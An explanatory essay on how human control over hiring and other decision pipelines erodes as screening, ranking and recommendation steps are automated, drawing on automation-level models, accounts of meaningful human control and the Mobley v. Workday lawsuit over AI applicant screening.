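# How human control erodes as decision pipelines are automated step by step

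## Decision pipelines and what it means to control one

A decision pipeline is the series of steps that turns a large number of cases into outcomes. Employers use one to choose a few hires from many applications. Content platforms use them for reported posts, lenders for loan requests and armed forces for possible targets. The steps vary, but most pipelines involve collecting information about each case, filtering out some cases, ranking the rest, making a recommendation, getting someone's approval and then acting. Software can take over any of these steps, and organisations often automate them one at a time while leaving the final approval to a named person. That person is still called the decision-maker, but how much of the decision they still make depends on what the earlier steps have already settled and on what "control" means.

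### One application, from submission to rejection

Suppose a woman and 599 other people apply to be a warehouse supervisor at a large retailer. A program reads her CV and copies it into fixed fields for employers, dates and certificates. If the program misreads the layout and leaves out four years of her experience, every later step uses the incomplete record.

The next step is filtering, which removes cases or options before a person sees them. The retailer requires five years' experience, which rules out 350 applications. Hers may be one of them because of the lost four years, in which case nobody at the retailer will have seen it.

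Suppose she gets through. The program scores and sorts the remaining 250 applications, and the recruiter has time to open about 40. This is prioritisation, which means ordering cases so that some get attention first and others late or never. Her application is ranked 112th, so it is still unopened when the job goes to someone else, even though neither the program nor the recruiter rejected it.

At place 31 she would be somewhat luckier. The recruiter opens her file, but "do not advance" is already selected and becomes final on Friday evening unless the recruiter changes it. By Friday afternoon the recruiter still has 25 files left to review. A default recommendation is a proposed outcome that takes effect unless a person acts, and an override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

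Finally, the hiring manager receives a shortlist of five and a single button that approves both the shortlist and all the rejections. If the manager could not change the result, or in practice never does, this is nominal review, meaning the approval goes on record but changes nothing. The program then sends the rejection email with the manager's signature. Software could have decided the applicant's case at any of these steps, and a person had her file open at only one of them.

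So the scope of a "final" decision depends on the steps before it. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a pseudonymous developer of AI tools in government, argues this from experience of having to follow legal advice that decision-making must not pass to AI. The example is a public consultation in which many people write in about a proposed law and software labels each response by theme. Picking out the main theme of a letter takes judgement and discards information, and policymakers then choose among the options that seem reasonable given the resulting picture. benjosaur makes an exception for steps that involve no judgement, such as forwarding a certain report to a certain address. Automating those takes nothing away from the people downstream, since there was only one correct way to do the step. Few steps in the retailer's pipeline are like that. Sending the email probably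 is. Reading the CV seems as if it should be, but the software can misread the layout.

### Stages and degrees of automation

Engineers who study how people work with machines have a standard way to describe such a process. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide it into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the retailer's case the two ends of the range might look like this:

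| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The recruiter reads CVs as applicants sent them | A program extracts a few fields and discards the rest |
| Analysing it | The recruiter compares candidates in a spreadsheet | A program gives each candidate a predicted score |
| Selecting a decision | A program lists everyone who meets the criteria | A program picks the five to interview |
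| Carrying it out | The recruiter writes to each applicant | Rejections go out with no further action |

An older scale by Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels along a single dimension. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers a full set of options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. At the top, it acts without consulting anyone. Replacing approval with a veto turns a suggestion into a default recommendation, and requires only a small change in software.

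A single scale would rate the retailer's process as reassuringly under human control, because a manager approves the list before anything happens. Splitting the process into stages shows that software has done nearly all the gathering and analysing, so the manager chooses freely, but only among options that a program has selected and described. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A recruiter who used to read CVs now checks scores, which takes a different and perhaps harder skill.

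The four stages don't show who determines the result. A manager who reads all 600 applications before approving has the same tasks in the same pipeline as one who approves without reading any.

### Formal and real authority

Economists describe this as the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions (Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*). In ordinary companies, people with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over the board, executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, thesis examiners who get involved only after the document is finished usually have to accept it.

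The explanation turns on information. In the model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent makes recommendations. Put a hiring manager and a human recruiter in those roles. Several candidates would be disastrous, so a manager who knows nothing about them would rather leave the post empty than pick at random. Two are worth considering. One of them is worth $B$ to the manager and the other is worth no more than an empty post. The manager finds out who is who with probability $E$, the recruiter with probability $e$, and with probability $\alpha$ the recruiter's favourite is also the manager's. An informed manager picks the best candidate. An uninformed manager with an informed recruiter accepts the recommendation. The manager's expected payoff is therefore

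$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of finding out.

With $B = 100$, $E = 0.2$, $e = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the manager knows the candidates and makes the choice in 20% of cases. In 72%, only the recruiter knows them, and the recruiter's choice goes through. In the other 8%, neither knows them and no one is hired. The manager could overrule the recruiter every time. But for an uninformed manager, accepting the recruiter's choice is worth 80 on average, refusing is worth nothing, and picking someone else at random is worse than nothing, so accepting is sensible.

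This manager overrides the recruiter only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens in $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.2$, or 3.6%, of cases. Suppose a second manager always knows the candidates ($E = 1$) and has a recruiter with nearly identical tastes ($\alpha = 0.96$). The override rate is $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.04$, which is also 3.6%. The rate is therefore the same for a manager who has given up most of the decision and one who has given up none of it. Aghion and Tirole list override counts among the possible measures of real authority, but warn that the counts are also distorted because agents who expect a refusal don't make the proposal.

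In the model, the marginal value of checking to the manager is $(1 - \alpha e)B$. With the first manager's numbers, that is 28. If the recruiter becomes perfectly informed and shares the manager's preferences 95% of the time, it drops to 5, and a manager with other things to do will check less. This is a reasonable response to good advice and doesn't require laziness or automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite available evidence against it). Overloaded managers also check less, because having many subordinates leaves less attention for each. Urgency reduces checking too. The less time there is before a decision loses its value, the more cursory the check, and if the recommender is trustworthy enough, the best policy is to sign without looking.

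Much of the paper is about motivation, since agents put in more effort when they expect to get their way. That part doesn't apply when a scoring program replaces the recruiter, because a program has no career to advance. The information gap remains in full, and so does the gap in aims, because a score may predict something close to what the manager wants, such as whether a candidate stays for a year, but not the same. When an employer buys a better program, gives each manager more vacancies or shortens the deadline, real authority moves towards the program even though the job descriptions stay the same.

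According to the paper, the person with the formal right can still keep some control in two cases. A superior who stays informed, intervenes on important matters and deliberately lets small ones go is not just rubber-stamping. An uninformed superior can make some use of the right to refuse if the recommender has evidence that others can check. The superior can then decline to sign until that evidence rules out the worst option.

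### Three accounts of control

We can know who has real authority and still not know whether a human controls the outcome in a sense that matters. Three imaginary employees of a public agency help show where several rival accounts of that kind of control disagree. The agency hires through a pipeline like the retailer's.

- The *agreeing official* reads every file and has approved 500 recommendations in a row, because all 500 were right.
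- The *uninformed official* has the same power to approve or refuse, but the screen shows only a name, a score and a green or red mark.
- The *rule-setting manager* chose the criteria and the cut-off score, and hasn't opened an application in years.

A person passes the **counterfactual test** if the outcome would have been different had they judged otherwise. The agreeing official passes, since a refusal would have stopped any of the 500. Unfortunately, the uninformed official also passes, because a refusal has the same effect even when it is a guess.

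The test can be improved by also asking whether the person would have judged differently if one of the recommendations had been wrong. The agreeing official would have, and the uninformed official would not. Control in this fuller sense requires that the facts affect the judgement and that the judgement affects the outcome. An unbroken run of approvals does not show whether either is true. The rule-setting manager fails the test on any single application, because the manager made no judgement about it, but passes on the cut-off score, because a different score would have produced different hires.

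The choice of cases also matters. A recruiter who opens 40 files out of 600 might pass the test on all 40 but has no judgement to vary on the other 560, so a test that covers only the cases that reached a person will overstate human control. Two conscientious recruiters would also disagree on some files, so a different result under automation in one case doesn't prove that a person lost influence over it. benjosaur makes this point about policy decisions and suggests comparing the whole distribution of outcomes with and without the software, but adds that even a shift in the distribution doesn't prove a loss of agency.

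**Tracking and tracing.** The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had said precisely what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. On that view, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is properly their own. An agoraphobic person who sees good reason to help someone in the street but can't go out fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

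Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two necessary conditions for human control of a system, which includes the people in it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. This means that if the reasons or facts had been different, the behaviour would have been different to match, a test they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but turned out to be detecting the snow behind the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A hiring program could have an excellent record for a similarly bad reason, and the record alone wouldn't reveal it.

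The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for the system. This extends how we think about a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink.

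The agreeing official does well on both conditions. The uninformed official's case depends on other people, because tracking doesn't require the system to respond to its operator's reasons. Responding to the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers can be enough, so the agency's hiring could be under meaningful human control even if the official at the screen contributes nothing to that control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check feasible. If the official had no way to find out what the score left out, responsibility moves back towards whoever built the screen.

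Writers on weapons disagree most sharply about whether someone in the rule-setting manager's position has control. Some, including Peter Asaro, hold that control requires a human decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure can keep control without one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough to secure it. They describe a case that would fit the agency well. The programmers know a system's limits but don't feel responsible for how others use it, because that's the commanders' job. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the system. Everyone means well, but no one person both understands the system and takes responsibility for its use. In hiring, this would be a vendor who knows that the program garbles certain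 CV layouts and a manager who takes full responsibility for the process but believes the program can read every CV.

The account has an acknowledged weakness. Whether a system tracks the relevant reasons depends on which reasons are relevant, and whose. The agency wants the post filled quickly, the law requires equal treatment, and applicants want someone to read what they wrote. People can therefore agree on every fact about a pipeline and still disagree about whether it is under control. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) identified an ambiguity in the framework and tried to resolve it so that designers could apply it more easily. Control in this sense also doesn't guarantee ethical conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and so, presumably, would an employer who sets a filter to exclude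 older applicants and understands what it does.

**Setting and achieving goals.** In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the writing on loss of control never defines what people stand to lose. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Winning the lottery doesn't meet this definition because no honest player can do it reliably, and making the sun rise doesn't because it will happen anyway.

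They name four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later. There must be a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The system must have what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses to handle the conditions in its environment. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

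This account most strongly supports the rule-setting manager's claim to control. Chin and colleagues compare control at a distance to a shepherd who moves the flock with a dog and doesn't direct each sheep. Similarly, a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time and leaves the driving to the drivers. So a manager who has never seen an application may still control hiring, as long as information about the results gets back to the manager. That condition can easily fail. The agency learns how the people it hired turned out but gets no such information about the people it rejected, so a filter that discards excellent candidates could run for years without producing any signal that the manager might notice.

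The uninformed official fails at sensing. Chin and colleagues argue that only the responses a system will actually use count towards requisite variety, not all those it is capable of, so a refuse button that the official never has grounds to press adds nothing to it.

The definition is awkward to apply to an official who agrees with the program's recommendations. If the recommendations are right anyway, correct outcomes are a foregone conclusion from the official's position, so by the letter of the definition the official doesn't control them. That seems too harsh. It may be better to say that the official's goal is to stop wrong recommendations from going through, which isn't a foregone conclusion as long as the program could err. The official then has control because of what would happen if the program did err, which is more or less the result of the repaired counterfactual test.

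The definition also lets companies, governments and even sufficiently goal-directed AI systems count as being in control, and Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. The agency could therefore be firmly in control of its hiring even if no individual official controls much of it. That may be the right answer for management, but it is less helpful to a rejected applicant who wants to know which person can explain the rejection and reverse it.

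That is a reason to put tracking and tracing at the centre when the subject is *human* authority. Meaningful human control then means that outcomes respond to human reasons (tracking) and that an informed, able person can answer for them (tracing). The counterfactual test is a weaker standard but much easier to apply in a real office, because a researcher can insert wrong recommendations and count how many get through, but can't directly measure responsiveness to moral reasons. The goal-based account is useful for people like the rule-setting manager, because it raises the question of what information, if any, comes back to them.

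### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents and product descriptions rarely use any of these accounts and instead refer to a "human in the loop". The standard definitions come from weapons policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that used the term for robots that may attack a target only on a person's order. With a "human on the loop", a person supervises a process that otherwise runs by itself, and "off" or "out of" the loop means that no human takes part. DiNapoli notes that the vocabulary is appealing because it is reassuring to find a place for ourselves somewhere on the diagram.

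*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to Sheridan's work on supervising robots from a distance, where it referred to an actual diagram. A robot's sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the motors, and the sensors pick up the result. When the circuit is extended to include a person who monitors and reprograms the robot, that person is literally in the loop, because they receive information, send commands and see the effects. The retailer's pipeline has no such circuit. It takes in data from many places and issues a rejection, but nobody routinely learns what effects the rejection has.

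The phrase "in the loop" also mixes two everyday meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means informing them, normally without expecting them to do anything, while being part of a control loop means issuing instructions that change what happens next. A recruiter who gets a copy of every rejection email is in the loop only in the first sense, but a brochure can use the same words for that recruiter and for one who decides each case. "On the loop" is even looser. Wilson and colleagues observe that it usually means a human could intervene but doesn't have to. They call the careless or promotional use of such phrases "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

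At the hiring agency, the labels are a poor guide to how much control each person has. The agreeing official and the uninformed official are equally in the loop, because no recommendation takes effect until they approve it, but only the agreeing official would catch a mistake. The rule-setting manager is out of the loop for every individual case, yet may well have more influence over who gets hired than the uninformed official does.

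Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give reasons why a person's presence isn't enough for control. People may be able to affect some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, as when a recruiter can reorder the shortlist but can't see whom the filter removed. They may have too little information or too few options. At the extreme, their job amounts to "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", as the weapons scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre put it. Even someone with real causal influence may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can and can't do. The label "human in the loop" doesn't specify what one would want to know about that person, namely what they can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in changes anything.

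### Where the worry came from

The fear that people might lose control of their technical systems without choosing to is much older than machine learning. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* that technique had become autonomous and followed its own laws. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner called one version of this idea "technological drift". He treated drift separately from technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Drift can happen without such a logic, when people adopt many technologies, each for narrow and sensible reasons, and the technologies interact in ways that nobody foresaw or intended.

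Authority drift is the same idea on the scale of a single pipeline. Real authority shifts through a series of changes, none of them adopted as a decision to delegate. Later writers on gradual disempowerment have extended the worry to whole societies. benjosaur gives an everyday example of the small-scale version, using birthday and work-anniversary messages on social media. Letting the software remember the date seems fine because the real decision is what to write. Letting it fill in the message then seems fine because the real decision is whether to send it. The implied next step is letting the software send the message too.

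Winner also described "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, explains as the process by which people adjust their ends to match the technical means they have. For example, an employer might want supervisors whom the warehouse staff trust, and buy a program that can read certificates and count years of service. After a few rounds of recruitment, the job description might ask for certificates and years of service instead of trust.

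## Filtering job applications before a person sees them

In hiring, filtering usually happens early, so even a careful recruiter chooses only among the applications that remain. Recruiters can read further down a ranking they distrust or override a recommendation they dislike, but neither option lets them consider an application that was removed before they saw it.

Political scientists debated this kind of influence well before employers had screening software. Robert Dahl and others had studied power in American cities by noting whose side won contested decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method overlooks anyone with enough power to keep an issue from coming up. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing once there. The minutes would show no dispute, although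 the policy's defenders got what they wanted.

A hiring filter gives someone agenda power, the ability to settle what other people get to decide about. A researcher who studied only the applications that recruiters opened might conclude that the recruiters were fully in charge, even if the filter had removed every applicant they would have preferred. In one way the recruiters are worse off than the professor, who knows what he didn't say, because they don't know which applicants the filter removed.

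According to Bachrach and Baratz, people have this power if they create or reinforce a barrier, consciously or not. Because they attribute the power to people, we should ask who put a hiring filter in place and who could remove it, though that turns out to be hard to answer.

### Knockout questions, score cut-offs and searches

A knockout question rejects everyone who gives a certain answer. Workday, a California company that supplies business software to more than 10,000 companies, said in a 2025 court brief that an employer can set its software to reject every applicant who is unwilling to relocate and to send the rejection email immediately or later. The employer chose this rule and can state it in a sentence, so it is the easiest kind of filter to check. It can still produce the wrong result if the data are incorrect, as they were for the warehouse applicant whose CV lost four years of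 experience when it was processed.

With a score cut-off, software estimates how well each applicant fits and someone sets the minimum score, much as lenders do with credit scores. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills it extracts from the job posting with those it extracts from the application. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the employer then sees one of four grades ("strong", "good", "fair" or "low") or a note that the score is pending or unavailable. The grades don't remove anyone by themselves, but a recruiter with 1,000 applications who opens only the "strong" ones is using the grades as a filter, perhaps without anyone having adopted that as a policy.

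A search leaves even less of a record. Workday's Fetch feature brings up past applicants for recruiters, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of recent court filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Applicants whom such a search doesn't bring up stay in the database without being rejected. They get no email, and there may be no recorded decision for them to challenge or for an auditor to count.

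Employers were leaving applications unread before they had software to filter them. Workday's brief mentions employers who review only candidates recommended by someone they know. The realistic alternative to a software filter is therefore rarely a recruiter who reads all 1,000 applications. It may be one who reads only the first 50, or only those from friends of the staff. A decent score could easily put better people in front of that recruiter, but whether it does depends on which applicants it screens out.

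### How much of the choice the filter makes

Suppose 1,000 people apply, software passes 10 of them and a recruiter picks one. We can compare the two steps by counting how many times each one halves the field. Going from $N$ candidates to $n$ takes $\log_2(N/n)$ halvings, or bits of selection:

$$\text{filter: } \log_2\frac{1000}{10} \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{recruiter: } \log_2\frac{10}{1} \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}.$$

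By this count the filter does two-thirds of the selecting. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits from each stage add up, and choosing one person from 1,000 always takes about 10 bits, however many stages the employer uses. At the retailer with 600 applicants, the experience filter cut the field to 250, which is 1.3 bits. The ranking and the recruiter's limited time cut it to 40, which is another 2.6 bits. The remaining 5.3 bits of selection happened after someone opened a file.

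The measure shows when an early step does a lot of narrowing, but it is a poor guide to what the recruiter has lost. Suppose the job is driving a lorry and the 990 rejected applicants have no licence. The filter still scores 6.6 bits, even though a recruiter who spent days reading every application would have ended up with the same 10 people.

If 90 of the 990 rejected applicants do have licences and are as good as the 10 who got through, the recruiter has lost nine-tenths of the people they could really have chosen, but the score is still 6.6 bits. It would be 6.6 even if the software picked 10 applicants at random. The best of those 10 would then rank, on average, about 91st out of the 1,000 (the formula is $(N+1)/(n+1)$, here $1001/11$).

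The bits also measure a step's contribution rather than a person's. If the recruiter wrote the licence rule, the filter is mostly applying the recruiter's own judgement, so it would be odd to describe those 6.6 bits as control the recruiter gave away.

So counting isn't enough, and someone has to look at the rejected applications. The employer could take 100 of the 990 at random, mix them with the 10 that passed and ask recruiters to judge them all without knowing which are which. If five of the 100 are worth interviewing, the 990 probably include about 50 such people. Even if none of the 100 is worth interviewing, there could still be up to about 27 good candidates among the 990, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out more than 10, recruiters would have to read about 240 rejected applications and find no good candidates, which is about a quarter of the reading that the filter saves.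 An employer could reduce the reading for each vacancy by pooling samples from many similar ones.

### Why wrongful rejections stay hidden

Employers have little reason to do this sampling, because nothing in their ordinary experience suggests a problem. Consider two employers who each receive 1,000 applications:

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates who applied | 10 | 100 |
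| Applications the filter passed | 10 | 10 |
| Good candidates among those passed | 8 | 8 |
| Good candidates the filter rejected | 2 | 92 |

Recruiters at both companies see eight good candidates out of 10 and would probably say that the filter works well. They are right at Employer A, but recruiters at Employer B never see the 92% of good candidates that the filter rejected.

Recruiters do notice when a filter passes obviously unsuitable people. They complain, and the employer or vendor tightens the criteria. A stricter filter tends to pass fewer bad candidates but also reject more good ones. Recruiters don't see the good candidates it rejects, so they don't complain about losing them, and corrections only make the filter stricter.

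Retraining can make this worse if the software is trained only on people the employer hired, because that data doesn't show how the other applicants would have done. The employer could get some of that information by putting a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants through to interview and tracking how they do, but it is hard to persuade a busy hiring manager to interview people the software rates as poor.

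Rejected applicants could in principle complain, but they don't know who else applied and often don't know that software was involved. Experts cite this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits over such tools, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Experiments on recruiters who receive AI recommendations don't cover applications rejected before a person sees them, because those recruiters can see the candidate's file.

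### How many applications nobody reads

There doesn't seem to be a good public estimate of how many applications employers reject unread, and the figures people quote mostly measure something else.

Surveys tend to measure how many employers use AI, rather than how many applications go unread. The Reuters report mentions numerous surveys in which more than 80% of US employers, and nearly all Fortune 500 companies, use AI tools in hiring, but those employers could still have someone open every application. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* repeats a figure of seven in ten companies from HireVue, which sells hiring software and so benefits if AI screening looks normal. That figure also covers AI in human resources generally, so it is an even weaker guide to how many applications go unread.

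Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period the lawsuit covers, which starts in September 2020. That figure includes applications that recruiters read in full before rejecting them. Workday's lawyers also had a reason to cite the largest number available, since they were arguing that the group of people suing would be too big to manage.

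*Hidden Workers* (2021), by Joseph Fuller, Manjari Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and Accenture, is probably the best-known survey evidence on wrongful rejection. They surveyed more than 2,000 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 88% agreed that their hiring process screens out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they don't match the exact criteria in the job description. It is striking that so many executives admit this, but their answers are a weak measure of wrongful rejection, because executives can't see the rejected candidates any better than recruiters can, and the survey didn't count how many people each filter removed. The survey is also five years old.

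The plaintiffs had described applying to around 600 employers, and Workday says in its latest filings that 112 of them had switched on one of the AI features at issue. That would be fewer than one in five, far below the rates in the adoption surveys. But these employers aren't a random sample, and the count comes from the defendant. It also leaves out knockout rules, which Workday doesn't regard as AI, so an employer with every AI feature switched off could still be rejecting most of its applicants automatically.

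A useful statistic would be the share of rejected applications that nobody opened. It would cover applicants removed by a knockout rule, those with low scores and those the recruiter never got to. Recruitment software could presumably log this.

### Many employers, one filter

A person wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps less if the second employer makes the same mistakes.

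Suppose ten employers each have a filter that wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good candidate is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same filter and it treats a candidate the same way every time, the chance is 20%, so 200 of 1,000 good candidates would be rejected by all ten. Good candidates average two wrongful rejections in both cases, and each employer has the same error rate, so no single employer could notice the difference, even by sampling the applications it rejected.

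*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can lose as well. When competing firms all adopt the same ranking algorithm, their hires can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. Firms that judge separately may spot good candidates whom others misjudged, and a shared algorithm removes that chance.

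Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. A match score depends on the job posting as well as the CV, and employers choose different settings, so two customers of one vendor may reject different people. But errors from a shared component would still recur across employers. If the vendor's program can't read the warehouse applicant's CV layout, the same four years will be missing from her record at every employer that uses it.

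This also creates a kind of authority that nobody formally holds. Each employer has the right to decide whom it hires, but a vendor with enough customers could come close to deciding who can work in an entire industry by changing how its software reads a CV.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of this kind of filtering is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a finance degree from Morehouse College. His account appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and got none. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that mirrored those of the job he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued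 Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Applicants who later joined the suit also described hundreds of quick rejections, some at hours when few people would be working, HR Dive reported.

Judge Rita Lin reasoned in the 2024 order that Workday was the common denominator in Mobley's rejections. She compared his experience to that of 100 qualified applicants like him all being rejected by one employer. Judges must accept a complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage, so she ruled only that the claim was plausible.

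Someone with a 2% chance of getting each job has a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, so 100 rejections alone wouldn't be remarkable. But Mobley alleges that he never got past the initial screening. If a candidate like him should pass screening even 10% of the time, the chance of 100 straight failures is about one in 38,000 (assuming the outcomes are independent). How suspicious the rejections are therefore depends heavily on whether he was qualified, which Workday's 2025 brief challenged. According to the brief, Mobley testified that he had no documentation or recollection of more than 20 of the jobs. He had applied in industries where he had no experience and had sometimes left relevant experience off his CV. Another plaintiff agreed that she didn't meet the basic qualifications for one role, and a third had got a job at Target by applying through Workday.

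The rejection at 1:50 a.m. doesn't prove that AI was involved, because a knockout rule written by the employer could send an email at any hour. The difference matters a great deal for the lawsuit, which is about Workday's own algorithms. It matters less for human control, since probably nobody read the application in either case.

Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it wasn't covered by the discrimination laws. In July 2024 Judge Lin disagreed, holding that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, whether people or software carry that function out. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. She allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed. Under that theory, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if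 nobody intended the harm.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join together on the age claim. Workday said that no one could belong to the group because its software doesn't make employment recommendations. Lin pointed out that the company's website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She also held that the claim didn't depend on automatic rejection, and that an applicant with a "low" skills match might count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether a "good" or a "fair" match would count. Two months later she extended the group to applicants whom HiredScore had screened, although Workday had bought that technology after the lawsuit began and called it a separate product, as HR Dive reported.

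The 2026 rulings on the law have mostly favored the plaintiffs. In March Lin confirmed that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought the order changed little, since courts had been allowing such claims for years (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

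The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say the customers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). She also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results in their legal work (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday has publicly cited its "rigorous" testing as a reason to trust the tools, but the privilege prevents outsiders from checking the results.

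**The November 2026 filings.** By September the plaintiffs were asking to turn the case into a class action, a request reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A hearing was due in March 2027. In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The quotations and figures from both filings come from Bot Mutiny.

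The filings concern Candidate Skills Match, Fetch and a third feature, Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a vacancy. Workday says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It says recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that a court would therefore have to assess job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

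Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that didn't. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a rejection as a sign of AI, but it is weak evidence about bias, because most employers reject or ignore most applicants. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications passed screening with the features on and off. If the age gap were the same either way, that would be strong evidence for Workday.

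Nobody in the case seems able to run that test. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because, according to Workday, the data from discovery didn't include it. The rejected applications belong to hundreds of employers who aren't being sued. The hearing on 9 March 2027 will address whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group, not whether the tools discriminate.

### How employer and vendor can each deny having decided

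An employer might switch on a skills-matching feature that grades an application "low". If the recruiter then opens only the "strong" and "good" applications and sends everyone else a mass rejection, the vendor can say that it rejected no one, because a grade has no effect until the employer acts on it. The employer can say that it never judged this applicant unsuitable and merely relied on a specialist product. Both may be right, even though the applicant was rejected without the recruiter seeing the file.

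These denials are persuasive only if a decision must belong to exactly one party. The rejection in this example depended on both the grade and how the recruiter used it, and changing either could have saved the application. The vendor and the employer each had control over the general policy, although nobody exercised judgement about this applicant. There is no reason for one party's share of the responsibility to cancel the other's.

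Lin avoids part of the problem by asking which task the employer handed over. She wrote that if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. A program that assesses candidates and recommends some of them does take part. Under this test, a rule against applicants who won't relocate is the employer's decision alone, while a vendor that grades applicants' skills participates in the decision.

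At a hearing, Lin put a harder hypothetical to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor sells a tool that it knows screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor can't be liable either, then apparently nobody is. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as the gap that agency law exists to close. The situation Lin described also clearly fails the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because nobody both understands the tool and answers for the hiring.

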